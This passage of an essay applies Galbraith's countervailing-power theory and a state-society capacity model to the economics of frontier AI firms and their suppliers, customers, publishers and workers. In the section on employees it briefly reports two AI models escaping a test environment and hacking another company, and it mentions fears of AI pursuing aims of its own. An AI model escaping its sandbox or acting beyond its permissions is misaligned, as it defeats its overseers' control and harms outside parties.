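The economist Tyler Cowen doubts that automation has done this much harm. In his conversation with Acemoglu, *Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite* (Cowen, 2026), he said that automation had created shared prosperity, and that labour's share of US income had fallen only from 62% to 60% if pay in company shares counts as wages. Acemoglu replied that automation clearly lowers labour's share in the firms and industries that adopt it. He said wages grew after the war because technology also created new tasks, which now account for 40% to 50% of the work Americans do. He thinks societies can choose the balance between automation and new tasks. Japanese and South Korean carmakers, and to some extent German ones, redesigned jobs to create new tasks when they brought in robots, while American carmakers did not.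 Cowen's figure counts against the claim that the link has already broken, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where Acemoglu is making a forecast.

Acemoglu's forecast is fairly cautious about timing. In Calcalist's *AI is bad for equality, the working class, and democracy*, he said he did not expect mass unemployment soon, only more inequality and fewer meaningful jobs. In *Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he told Lichtenberg (2026) that liberal democracy could not survive if 50% to 70% of people became jobless and felt dispensable, but he also said there was little evidence of wide AI adoption beyond coding.

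Part of the disagreement between Hammond and Acemoglu is about who will have AI. Hammond expects powerful systems to spread widely, which would make them hard for a government to control. Acemoglu fears that a few companies will dominate. Hindustan Times' *Liberalism cannot survive without shared prosperity* quotes his new book as warning against leaving the choice between AI's possible paths to "a handful of tech companies". Acemoglu is also more hopeful about recovery, since a country that has recently left the corridor still has some of its old balance and can return, as West Germany did after the Nazis.

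### AI in the numerical example

Bullock and colleagues make their argument in words rather than equations. In the model, AI could widen the gap between state and society, make it easier or harder for either to build capacity, or keep the economy productive without society's help.

The invented example began with the state's capacity at 0.6 and society's at 0.3. For each side, the gain from a unit of capacity is 1 minus the gap between them, and the cost is 0.5 below the threshold of 0.35 and 0.3 above it. If AI raises the state's capacity to 0.9 without changing society's, the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.6 and the gain falls from 0.7 to 0.4. The elite keeps investing because the gain still exceeds its cost of 0.3, but society, whose cost is 0.5, stops, and its capacity gradually falls to zero. If AI also makes it easier for people to organise, so that society's cost falls to 0.35, society keeps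 investing and eventually catches up.

| Effect of AI | State | Society | Gain | State's cost | Society's cost | Long-run outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Inclusive |
| Stronger state | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.5 | Despotic |
| Stronger state, cheaper organising | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.35 | Inclusive |
| Stronger society | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | Inclusive |
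| Stronger society, damaged state | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Weak |

Society would still have stopped if a small saving had lowered the cost to 0.45. AI tools for campaigners and unions therefore help only if they save enough to make up for the state's lead.

Lowering the cost of state-building also makes despotism harder to escape. If AI cuts the elite's cost to 0.2, a despotic state's strength settles at 0.8 instead of 0.7, and society's strength must exceed 0.3 instead of 0.2 before further effort is worthwhile. This example assumes that both sides build at the same pace. In the full model, the side with lower costs invests more, so a cost advantage can lead to a gap in strength.

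Hammond's outcome is harder to produce from the same starting point. Even if AI raises society to 1, a state at 0.6 is only 0.4 behind and keeps building capacity. It stops only if AI also pushes its capacity below 0.35. The numbers are invented, but an established state is presumably well above its threshold, which protects it. Hammond's outcome therefore depends less on how powerful private organisations become than on whether AI damages the state's existing capacity, for example by overloading its courts and tax offices.

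The model cannot easily represent an elite that stops needing a productive society. Its basic version fixes output at 1, so the elite never needs society to produce anything. If output depends on society's capacity, people have an extra reason to build that capacity, because it increases both the output being contested and their chance of winning it. AI that produced the output without them would remove that reason. But the elite in the model can invest only in the state, so the model cannot represent the change Kulveit and colleagues fear most, in which an elite that funded schools because it wanted skilled workers closes them when it no longer does.

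### Where the translation strains

The model has no place for companies, and this matters even more here. By the late 2030s in Hammond's scenario, the federal government has handed much of its work to companies such as Amazon, Palantir and SpaceX. If these companies count as part of society, society looks very strong at a time when most of its members may have lost their jobs and influence. Bullock and colleagues' term "non-state actors" has the same problem, because it covers both a neighbourhood association and a company worth trillions of dollars.

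The model also assumes that people make up both sides. Frederick William built Prussia's state by hiring tax collectors and soldiers, who came from the society he was taxing and could in principle have refused. The equations leave out this possibility of refusal, an omission that did little harm while every state had to recruit people. A state that built its capacity out of AI would not face such refusals, yet the equations would treat it just like Prussia. They even imply that a longer-lived ruler favours balance, since the country always ends up balanced if the players are patient enough. Few people would expect that outcome from an AI administration that faced neither old age nor succession. If AI systems pursued aims of their own, as Bullock and colleagues fear they might, they would be a third player, and the two-sided model would no longer describe the situation.

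### Telling the two directions apart

Hammond's scenario would gain support if audit rates and tax revenue fell while the economy grew, and if courts and regulators dealt with a shrinking share of the cases before them. Budget cuts could produce the same pattern, so it would help to compare similar agencies with and without good AI tools. If only those with the tools keep up with AI-written filings, the problem is slow adoption, which a government can fix.

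The signs of a slide towards despotism would be a government that enforced more rules with fewer staff, and citizens who won fewer court cases against it and rarely got a bad rule repealed. Strict enforcement alone would not be enough evidence, because a legislature that quickly changed the rules people complained about would still be under society's control. Acemoglu's fear could come true without new surveillance if wages fell and support for democracy then fell too.

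Both failures could happen in the same country. The IRS already audits many low-paid workers because their returns are easy to check. If AI makes simple returns even easier to check while the rich use it to make theirs more complicated, the state will enforce tax law strictly against low-paid workers and hardly at all against the rich. The national audit rate could stay level throughout, so audit rates for each income group are a better measure.

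## How countervailing power works in markets

Galbraith's theory starts with the large companies that Acemoglu and Robinson's model leaves out. When he published *American Capitalism* in 1952, a few corporations accounted for much of American production. Economic theory implied that they could overcharge customers and underpay workers, yet the economy was doing well and few people seemed powerless against them. Galbraith thought economists had been looking for restraints on corporate power in the wrong place.

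### Restraint from across the market

Economists had looked to competition to limit the power of firms. A mill owner who overcharged for cloth would lose customers to other mills, and an employer who underpaid would lose workers to other employers. Customers only had to pick the best offer. But competition weakens when three or four firms share a market. New firms find it hard to enter, and the existing ones learn not to cut prices, since a price war would hurt them all.

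In the book's central chapter, reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), Galbraith argued that strong customers or strong suppliers provide the restraint in such markets. A powerful seller's customers have reason to organise, both to protect themselves and to win a share of the seller's excess profits. Galbraith therefore called countervailing power "self-generating". Economists already had a theory of *bilateral monopoly*, in which a single seller faces a single buyer, but he avoided the term because the theory treated the pairing as an accident.

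Galbraith's clearest case was labour. In the early 1920s American steelworkers had a 12-hour day and a 72-hour week, with a 24-hour stint every fortnight when the shifts changed. Customers who disliked one mill's prices could go to another or do without steel, but workers usually couldn't move and needed a job. Galbraith thought the United Steelworkers existed more because of the steel companies' power than because of any organiser's talent. The strongest American unions were generally in industries with strong corporations, such as cars, rubber and electrical goods. Farm workers had no significant union, because most farmers had no monopoly profits to share. In California, where large farmers did have power over their workers, there had been persistent attempts to organise, which supports his point.

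Coal miners and garment workers fit the theory less well because they had strong unions but weak employers. Galbraith argued that these unions had taken over regulating prices from managers who could not do it themselves. In *The Counterfeit Concept of Countervailing Power*, a hostile review, the Trotskyist writer Vance (1954) asked how a union could share monopoly profits that did not exist. Galbraith had conceded that no single theory could explain all unions, but these exceptions show that workers can organise without a powerful employer to provoke them.

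Galbraith's other main case was large retailers. A chain store depends on low prices to attract enough customers, so it presses its suppliers to charge less. It can threaten to make the goods itself, or offer a supplier all its business in return for a discount. More often, according to Galbraith, it leaves the supplier unsure of its plans. A manufacturer that has planned its production around one customer's orders will make large concessions to keep them. Sears, Roebuck bought tyres at 29% to 40% below the market price. Carmakers and oil companies escaped this pressure by controlling their own distribution.

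### Groups that need help to organise

Farmers had plenty of reason to organise, because hundreds of thousands of them sold to a few meat packers and dairies and bought from a few makers of machinery and fertiliser. Their cooperatives did well at buying but badly at selling. In a passage Vance quotes at length, Galbraith attributes the difference to whether farmers can benefit without contributing. A selling cooperative must sometimes hold goods back to get a better price, but it can't control how much its members produce, and a farmer who stays out can sell everything at the higher price. A buying cooperative can keep its savings for its members. Farmers who wanted better prices for their crops eventually turned to the federal government.

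The government also helped workers through the Wagner Act of 1935, which protected their right to form unions and bargain collectively. Plotke (2008), in *The Wagner Act, Again*, argues that the act played a major part in the rise of the new industrial unions, and credits its passage to progressive liberals allied with a mass labour movement. This timing fits poorly with the idea that countervailing power arises by itself. Steelworkers had strong reasons to organise when they were working 72 hours a week, but they built a lasting union only after the law changed. The law also constrained workers by concentrating bargaining on wages and working conditions and by helping unions to prevent unauthorised strikes.

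Galbraith thought the state should support countervailing power rather than simply wait for a balance to appear, and he described this support as perhaps the federal government's main domestic task in peacetime. Meissner (1953) objected in an early review, *John Kenneth Galbraith*, that powerful groups often try to take over the government and then use it to suppress their opponents. The theory therefore depends on a government that the strongest groups have not captured, and on legal rights to speak and organise.

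Some groups never organise, even though they would benefit. House-builders in Galbraith's time, for example, were small firms that competed fiercely for customers. Many reformers blamed high house prices on restrictive building codes and on deals between builders, unions and local politicians. Galbraith doubted that abolishing all of these would make houses much cheaper, because each builder would still buy small quantities of materials from powerful suppliers.

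### When demand is excessive

Galbraith argued that countervailing power stops working when demand exceeds what industry can supply, as it does during strong inflation. A seller with a queue of other customers has little reason to fear losing one, so a strong buyer has no bargaining power over its suppliers. Even unorganised workers can then get higher wages, because employers need them.

Demand also changes the bargain between a union and an employer. When demand is weak, a wage rise comes largely out of profits, so the employer resists, and Galbraith regarded an occasional strike as a healthy sign. When demand is strong, the employer can grant the rise and charge customers more. In the passages Vance quotes, Galbraith says the union and employer form a coalition at the customers' expense. He finished the book after the Korean War had begun, when he expected inflation rather than depression,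 so he thought countervailing power might soon stop working as a restraint.

### Stigler's question

At an American Economic Association session on the book in December 1953, George Stigler gave a paper called *The Economist Plays with Blocs*, published the following year. According to the extracts in Vance, Stigler called countervailing power "a dogma, not a theory". He saw no reason why a few large buyers facing a few large sellers should eliminate monopoly profits instead of just dividing them differently. He added that the existing theory of bilateral monopoly contradicted Galbraith.

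Suppose consumers' demand for a product is P = 100 − Q, where P is the retail price and Q is the number of units sold. Each unit costs the supplier 20 to make, and retailers have no costs except the wholesale price, w.

A monopoly retailer earns (100 − Q − w)Q, which is highest when Q = (100 − w)/2. A monopoly supplier that can set w knows how the retailer will respond, and so earns

(w − 20)(100 − w)/2

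This is highest when w is 60. The retailer then buys 20 units and sells them at 80, a price that includes both firms' mark-ups.

Now suppose the retailer becomes strong enough to buy at cost, so w falls to 20. It sells 40 units at 60. Consumers gain because one of the mark-ups is gone, but they still pay three times what the product costs to make. The price falls to 20 only if retailers that buy at cost also compete with one another.

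| Retailers | Wholesale price | Retail price | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Retailers' profit | Consumers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many competing, weak buyers | 60 | 60 | 40 | 1,600 | 0 | 800 |
| One, weak buyer | 60 | 80 | 20 | 800 | 400 | 200 |
| One, strong buyer | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 1,600 | 800 |
| Many competing, strong buyers | 20 | 20 | 80 | 0 | 0 | 3,200 |

Consumers' gain is the difference between the most they would have paid for the units they bought and what they did pay.

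Whether consumers gain depends on how the strong retailer came about. If there was already only one retailer, its new strength brings the price down from 80 to 60. If many competing shops merged to form it, they had been buying and selling at 60. After the merger, the whole profit of 1,600 moves from the supplier to the retailer, and consumers still pay 60. If the merged retailer gets less than the full discount, consumers are worse off than before, because at a wholesale price of w it charges (100 + w)/2, which is more than 60 whenever w is more than 20.

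Galbraith's own examples suggest that businesses can bargain together and still compete for customers. Independent department stores and food shops did this by forming joint buying organisations. Similarly, a company that negotiated a discount from an AI developer would pass the savings on to its customers only if it had to compete for them.

Galbraith largely accepted this point about retailers. In his paper at the 1953 session, parts of which Vance reproduces, he said his critics were probably right that chain stores passed on their savings because retailing was still competitive. He admitted that he had been reluctant to rely on competition at that stage of his argument. This was a substantial concession, because he had offered countervailing power as a replacement for competition, but in retailing it helped only the retailer unless retailers also competed with each other.

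He also said that low prices had been the wrong test. A rich society could afford more expensive coal if that brought order to the coalfields, and he valued countervailing power mainly because it reduced social tension. This is a reasonable defence of unions and farm cooperatives, whose members are the people they are supposed to protect, but a much weaker defence of a chain store, which belongs to its shareholders.

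### What later models assume and find

Economists later tried to supply the theory that Stigler had found missing. Gaudin explains that a merger between retailers has two opposing effects. The merged firm can bargain for lower wholesale prices, but it also has fewer rivals and can charge consumers more. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly the remaining retailers compete.

Thomas von Ungern-Sternberg (1996) modelled a monopoly supplier that bargains with several identical retailers. If the retailers compete only moderately, having fewer of them raises consumer prices, because each retailer's mark-up grows. If competition forces them to sell at cost, having fewer of them lowers consumer prices, because they pass on whatever they gain in bargaining.

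Dobson and Waterson (1997), in *Countervailing Power and Consumer Prices*, allowed for differences between shops, so that some customers would pay more to keep using the one they liked. They found that a fall in the number of retailers lowers prices only when consumers see the shops as very close substitutes. Even then, the supplier may protect its profits by refusing to supply some retailers, so consumers may not benefit.

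In both models, removing a retailer increases both the buying power and the selling power of those that remain. *Dominant Retailers and the Countervailing-Power Hypothesis* (Chen, 2003) separates these effects. In its model, one dominant retailer gains bargaining power while many small shops continue to take the market price as given. The supplier earns less from the dominant retailer, so it cuts its price to the small shops to sell more through them, and retail prices fall. Consumers would not benefit without the small shops. Society as a whole may still lose, because some sales move to less efficient shops.

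This is some support for Galbraith, but it is fragile. In a later model with several large retailers alongside the small ones, countervailing power does not help consumers. Snyder (2008), in *Countervailing Power*, a survey for an economics dictionary, notes that there is no standard model of bargaining between a few large buyers and a few large sellers, so the results depend heavily on which model an economist picks.

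There are also several explanations for why big buyers get discounts, and not all of them involve power. Delivering to one warehouse may be cheaper than delivering to fifty shops. A large buyer may be able to make the product itself. Another explanation applies when each extra unit costs the supplier more to produce. Suppose the first unit costs 1, the second 2, and so on up to 10 for the tenth. A customer who wants one unit is bargaining over the tenth, which costs 10. A customer who wants five is bargaining over the last five, which cost 8 each on average, so the supplier can accept a lower price per unit.

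The evidence that large buyers get discounts is mixed. Early studies across industries often found that suppliers facing concentrated buyers had lower profits, as Galbraith's theory predicts. Later studies of pharmaceuticals and hospital services, which Snyder also reviews, found discounts for large buyers only where suppliers competed with each other. This partly fits Galbraith's observation that a strong buyer could play one seller off against another. But the later findings also suggest that size is of limited use against a true monopolist, which is where customers need it most.

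Even when buyers get discounts, consumers may not benefit. Alexander (2020), in *Countervailing Power*, cites several studies in which hospital prices were lower where health insurance was more concentrated. Patients' premiums still went up. Alexander also describes work by Dranove and colleagues, which found that consumers gain from mergers between intermediaries only if the suppliers face little competition, the intermediaries sell in a highly competitive market, and the merging firms are not close competitors. Dranove and colleagues thought few markets would meet all three conditions.

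### Two powers against everyone else

Alexander's broader objection is that the two powerful sides may stop restraining each other and exploit everyone else. A monopoly supplier and a monopoly retailer will soon notice that they can both profit from a monopoly price, and both will want to keep rivals out. If they do this without an agreement, it is legal under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law. Alexander writes for the American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for competition and opposes relaxing the law to let firms build countervailing power.

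In the example, the most the two firms can earn together is 1,600, by selling 40 units at 60. If they bargain over a total payment instead of a price per unit, they will choose that quantity whatever their relative strength, which will decide only how they split the money. This is better for consumers than two separate mark-ups, which pushed the price to 80. But consumers still pay 60 when they could pay 20, and both firms have a reason to block any newcomer who would sell for less.

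Alexander claims that bilateral monopoly "very nearly guarantees" coordination. This is probably too strong, since negotiations sometimes fail and both sides lose sales. But open conflict between two powers doesn't refute the objection, because they can fight over their shares while agreeing that customers should pay as much as possible. Galbraith himself describes such coalitions, between unions and employers during inflation and between builders, unions and politicians in housing.

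A buyer strong enough to face a powerful supplier can also use its strength on weak ones. *"Buyer Power" and Economic Policy* (Noll, 2004) describes buyer power as the mirror image of monopoly, because the buyer can force prices below the competitive level. The US government won an antitrust case against A&P, the largest grocery chain of its time, that concerned the company's use of its buying power. Galbraith thought the prosecution was a mistake. He also opposed the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricted discounts to large buyers, because it did not distinguish original power from power that had developed in response to it. That distinction is hard to apply to a chain that buys from hundreds of suppliers, some huge and others very small.

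The objection is weaker when the people who need protection are one of the two powers. Alexander accepts that consumers could gain from bilateral monopoly if they bargained as a single buyer, but says this almost never happens unless the government buys on their behalf. Scandinavian consumer cooperatives came closer than most to bargaining this way. Galbraith believed that Americans had few such cooperatives because chain stores had already won most of the available savings, and he considered the chains about as efficient at bargaining. He may be right about wholesale prices, but a cooperative returns its savings to its members even when it has no competitors, while a chain has no obligation to pass its savings on to customers.

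### Galbraith's change of mind

In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith no longer expected countervailing power to restrain large corporations. In his review, *Professor Galbraith and American Capitalism* (1968), the Marxist political theorist Ralph Miliband wrote that Galbraith now thought unions were in decline, corporations shaped what consumers wanted, and the state served the goals of the industrial system. In 1962, the 500 largest industrial corporations held well over two-thirds of all assets used in American manufacturing.

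Galbraith was less alarmed by this than might be expected. He argued that power inside the corporation had passed from owners and top managers to a large group of engineers, planners and other specialists, whom he called the "technostructure". Miliband replied that Galbraith had no real evidence for this, and that experts mostly work out how to implement policies their superiors have chosen. He cited a *Fortune* article which found that an individual or a single family held a controlling stake in about 150 of the 500 largest industrial companies. Even if Galbraith was right about the specialists, spreading decisions among a company's staff would not give its customers any way to resist those decisions.

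Galbraith later returned, at least partly, to his first view. In a new introduction to *American Capitalism*, he again called countervailing power the best answer to economic power, though he acknowledged that unions had weakened. In 2001 he wrote that he had perhaps carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

The decline of unions is hard to explain if countervailing power generates itself. Membership fell from about 35% of the American workforce in 1955 to around 16% in 1993, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Labor in Balance*, even though large corporations remained. The newspaper pointed to the shift from industry to services, and to the unions' view that the Reagan and Bush administrations had sided with management. Both explanations suggest that workers' need for protection was not enough to sustain their unions once jobs moved to workplaces that were harder to organise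 and the government stopped helping.

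## Who can bargain against the dominant AI firms

Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train the most capable AI models. These *frontier developers* each depend on suppliers, customers and staff who might be able to restrain them. The kind of restraint Galbraith described requires a believable threat to withhold something the company needs, such as chips, revenue, data or labour. AI makes some of these threats less believable because it may eventually replace what the other side withholds.

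### Where the supply chain narrows

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman trace a request for a joke from ChatGPT through four layers of industry: the application (ChatGPT), a model (GPT-4, in their example), Microsoft's cloud, and chips that Nvidia designs and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes.

Many companies make AI applications, but far fewer supply the computing and chips they run on. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate cloud computing. Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market for the graphics processors (GPUs) used to train AI models. Only Samsung makes chips as small and powerful as TSMC's, and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print the smallest circuits, which cost up to $200 million each.

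The market for AI models tends towards concentration because frontier models are expensive to train and cheap by comparison to run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate that the computing power to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. Spending on training the largest models had been roughly tripling every year, and at that rate training a frontier model would cost nearly $4 billion in 2026.

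Suppose training a model costs $130 million and answering each question costs one cent. A company that answers a billion questions spends an average of 14 cents on each, while a company that answers 100 billion spends about 1.1 cents. The larger company can charge a price that would ruin the smaller one. It can also use the same model to edit text, find errors in code and give health advice, so its advantage extends across industries.

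### The case that rivalry is already strong

So far, however, the model makers have competed fiercely. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, GPT-4 was well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 labs had surpassed the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where users compare two models' answers, OpenAI's best model had only a 55% chance of beating Google's and a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place 17 months after he founded it. OpenAI had also cut the cost of generating text by 92% in less than 20 months.

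These rankings are two years old, but they support a serious argument against intervening. Large firms pay for training runs that small firms could not afford, and customers get the results for little more than the cost of running the model. Korinek and Vipra mention the risk that competition authorities will fight "the previous war" by treating AI labs like Amazon, Facebook and other digital platforms, which some critics say the authorities were too slow to restrain. Concentration in the industry would also hardly matter if Acemoglu is right in estimating that generative AI will add only 0.07% a year to growth over a decade.

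The weak point in this argument is that prices near running costs do not pay for training. In the example, if competition pushes the price down to one cent, no company recovers the $130 million. Companies can cover the loss for a while with investors' money or profits from another business, but eventually prices have to rise or some companies have to leave the market. Fierce competition today could therefore still leave only two or three firms later. Competition also does little for people who are not customers, as the pressure on Boeing's regulators showed.

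### Suppliers with a stake in their customers

Nvidia could badly hurt a frontier developer by sending its chips to someone else, and a cloud company could do the same by refusing to renew a contract. AI has strengthened these suppliers, because better models have so far required more computing power. But many of them own shares in the companies they supply. By late 2024, Microsoft and Nvidia had invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, had invested in Anthropic. Google also trains models that compete with Anthropic's.

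A supplier that owns a stake in an AI lab loses more money if it withholds supply. Suppose a cloud company would earn 10 from its contract with a lab and also owns a fifth of the lab. If cutting off the lab would reduce the lab's value by 100, the cloud company would lose 10 on the contract and 20 on its shares. It can still bargain over price, because it keeps all of any increase and bears only a fifth of the cost through its shares. But it has much less reason to enforce a limit on what the lab does to other people.

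In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, ordered Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether these ties gave dominant firms "undue influence" or privileged access. The ties can also exclude rivals. In its October 2024 funding round, OpenAI insisted that investors, including Nvidia, agree not to back its competitors, but by late 2026 Nvidia was backing both OpenAI and Anthropic.

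Suppliers may use their bargaining power mainly for their own benefit. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that the Justice Department has explored whether Nvidia unfairly offered more AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment and processors from Groq, a chip startup whose technology Nvidia had licensed. Nvidia declined to comment, and an investigation is not evidence of wrongdoing. Google designs its own chips with Broadcom, and AMD has billion-dollar deals with several labs. If these alternatives become good enough, Nvidia will lose some of its power over AI companies and be less able to restrain them.

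### Corporate and government customers

A dispute over the programming tool Cursor is the clearest recent test of bargaining power between a frontier developer and a large customer. Cursor gives programmers access to models from several companies, including OpenAI. SpaceX, which also owns xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in mid-August 2026. OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, that it would stop supplying Cursor on 12 November. OpenAI had a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership, and it said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service. It noted that Elon Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had broken those terms.

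OpenAI extended access when the deadline came, and on 2 December it announced a new agreement. According to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*, Cursor, now called Grok Build, will keep its access to OpenAI's models and gain access to the most capable ones, under "stronger protections" for how SpaceX may use them. Neither side disclosed the financial terms.

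OpenAI has not explained the change. Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* relays guesses by the news site TechCrunch. OpenAI may have wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and SpaceX may have wanted to protect a product that had just cost it $60 billion. SpaceX might also hope to rent data centres to OpenAI, as it reportedly does to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. If OpenAI did want the revenue, a big customer made it back down. But OpenAI may equally have used the deadline to get the protections it wanted. Nobody outside the two companies can tell which. The programmers who depended on the tool had no part in the negotiations.

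Most companies have far less bargaining power than SpaceX. Their main threat is to switch to another model, which works only while several models are about equally good. Some also have data that a developer would value, such as a manufacturer's production records or a hospital's treatment records. These companies can use their data to adapt a model to their own needs without giving the data away, and they would be unwise to give it up for little in return.

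Governments are large customers too, but they often buy separately. In the United States, nearly seven in ten state and local agencies have adopted generative AI or are introducing it, according to an Ernst & Young survey cited in newmoney's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στην εργασία*, a Greek report on American unions. One city's threat to buy elsewhere presumably matters little to a frontier developer. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest adding competition goals to government purchasing rules. They also propose "public options", meaning computing power or other resources provided by the government. A public option could improve the government's bargaining position even if few people used it, because officials could refuse a bad contract and still have access to AI.

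### Models that anyone can download

Customers can leave a dominant AI firm more easily if they can run a model themselves. An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. On the November 2024 leaderboard, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 scored 1,267 and the top model scored 1,340, a gap that means users would have preferred the top model's answer about 60% of the time. A free model that good limits what anyone can charge for ordinary work such as summarising documents. It limits prices less when customers need the best model, for example to find security flaws before an attacker with a better model does.

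Open-weight models are also expensive to train, and a developer needs a reason to give them away. Meta made its money from advertising, so free models did not undercut its main business. It had also started late, and Korinek and Vipra think free distribution was the only way for its first Llama model to matter. Meta's licence excluded companies with 700 million or more monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting. A company with such reasons could stop releasing models if they changed, although people would keep the versions they had already downloaded.

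Narechania and Sitaraman are sceptical for another reason. A business that runs its own model still has to buy chips or rent them from a cloud company, so open-weight models do nothing about concentration in chips and cloud computing. They add that dominant platforms have previously used open-source software to entrench themselves.

Nvidia's latest acquisition lends some support to this concern. In September 2026 it confirmed it was buying Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, for $12.93 billion. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027. More than 18 million people and 200,000 companies use the site and have shared at least 3 million models on it, according to Nvidia's figures in UA.News' *US Justice Department reviews Nvidia’s $12.9 billion deal with Hugging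 Face*.

Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will keep working with a range of chip, cloud and AI providers. It also has a commercial reason to keep open-weight models popular, since thousands of businesses running their own models would buy chips and make Nvidia less dependent on a few giant customers. Its interests differ from those of Hugging Face's users when a model runs just as well on a competitor's chips. A website can influence which chips users choose through what it recommends and which hardware it supports best, without removing anything.

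### Publishers and their data

Newspapers and other rights-holders can withhold text used to train AI models. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's software for collecting web pages, and *The New York Times* had sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. Blocking is easy, but it works only on future articles and can't remove what a model has already learned. OpenAI also loses little when a single newspaper holds out if a hundred others report the same events.

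Publishers would have more bargaining power if they licensed their work together. But they would then face the same difficulty as Galbraith's farmers, because a publisher that stayed outside the group could sell its own licence at the higher price the group negotiated. Developers can also train models on *synthetic data*, which other models generate, instead of publishers' work. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that synthetic data made up about 70% of GPT-5's training data.

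The economist Joshua Gans distinguishes the data that trains a model from the data it receives when someone uses it. Publishers probably have more bargaining power when a chatbot looks up today's news than when a developer trains a new model, because synthetic text cannot supply new facts such as who won yesterday's election. But expensive licences could protect the firms that publishers are trying to restrain, since an established developer can afford to pay every publisher and a new company may not be able to.

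### Unions where employers use AI

Most recent union victories over AI have been against employers that use the technology. In Oakland, California, city workers feared that AI would monitor them and misjudge their work. On 22 October 2026 their union authorised a strike with 94.1% support. Newmoney reports that the city then agreed to a three-year contract that requires it to retrain or reassign people whose jobs AI threatens instead of laying them off, and that the union put off a strike planned for 5 November.

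Yale University's unions have found bargaining harder. By mid-October they had been negotiating for 14 months over pay, benefits and limits on AI tools. Connecticut Public's *Yale workers demand fair contract, and reins on AI* (2026) describes a union report which claims that Yale introduced an AI tool called Clarity, in which it had invested $150 million, without the 90 days' notice its agreement requires. One library assistant said that such tools compete directly with her work. An assistant in the physics department said they often doubled the work by writing "word salad" emails. Both complaints can be true, but the unions' bargaining power depends on how well the tools work. If they are poor, a strike would hurt Yale because it still needs its clerical workers, but the university may be able to wait a strike out if the tools improve.

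Oakland's contract addresses this problem by protecting workers while the city still needs them. But it lasts only three years, and AI may be able to do more of the work by the time the union has to renegotiate. And while the contract restrains the city, it has little effect on the companies that sell the city the software.

Some workers have more direct leverage over the AI companies. In September, about 14,000 security officers who guard offices in California, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, authorised a strike. Software cannot easily replace these guards, but The News International's *14,000 security workers at OpenAI, Anthropic authorize strike* (2026) notes that staffing agencies employ them, so their dispute is with the agencies and only indirectly with the companies they guard.

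Since 30 October 2026, British law has required employers to let union representatives in to recruit members or face fines of up to £500,000. Google agreed to give the union Prospect access to its more than 7,000 British staff, and Meta had already made a similar agreement covering 5,000. Access does not give Prospect the right to bargain. It must first recruit enough members to apply for recognition, according to ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*. Lianhe Zaobao's *顺应新劳工法 谷歌英国允许工会进入办公室招募会员* puts union membership in Britain's private sector at about 12%, down from nearly 22% thirty years ago.

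### The people who build the models

Among staff, researchers have the most leverage over frontier developers, because they are scarce and rivals want to hire them. In 2018 Google employees campaigned against Project Maven, a contract to analyse military drone footage with AI, and sent an open letter to the chief executive. Google agreed not to renew the contract.

Executives later became less accommodating. In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, the organiser JS Tan told Smith that companies began to retaliate against people who wrote open letters or started union drives, and then carried out mass layoffs when cheap credit ended. Google fired employees in 2024 for protesting against its cloud contract with the Israeli government.

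Another open letter appeared in July 2026, soon after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 employees of frontier developers eventually signed it. They argued that competition kept any company or country from slowing down alone.

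The letter shows that worry about the pace of AI is common inside the industry, but it did little to test employees' power over their employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and nobody threatened to stop work. The blogger Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that it asked only for preparations, not an immediate slowdown, which helped people with different views to sign. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, one signatory from Google thought deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but preferred a plan to a panicked response.

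OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond. In September Amodei went further and said the industry should slow down. The letter may have made that easier to say, but so did the hacking incident, and it's hard to separate their effects.

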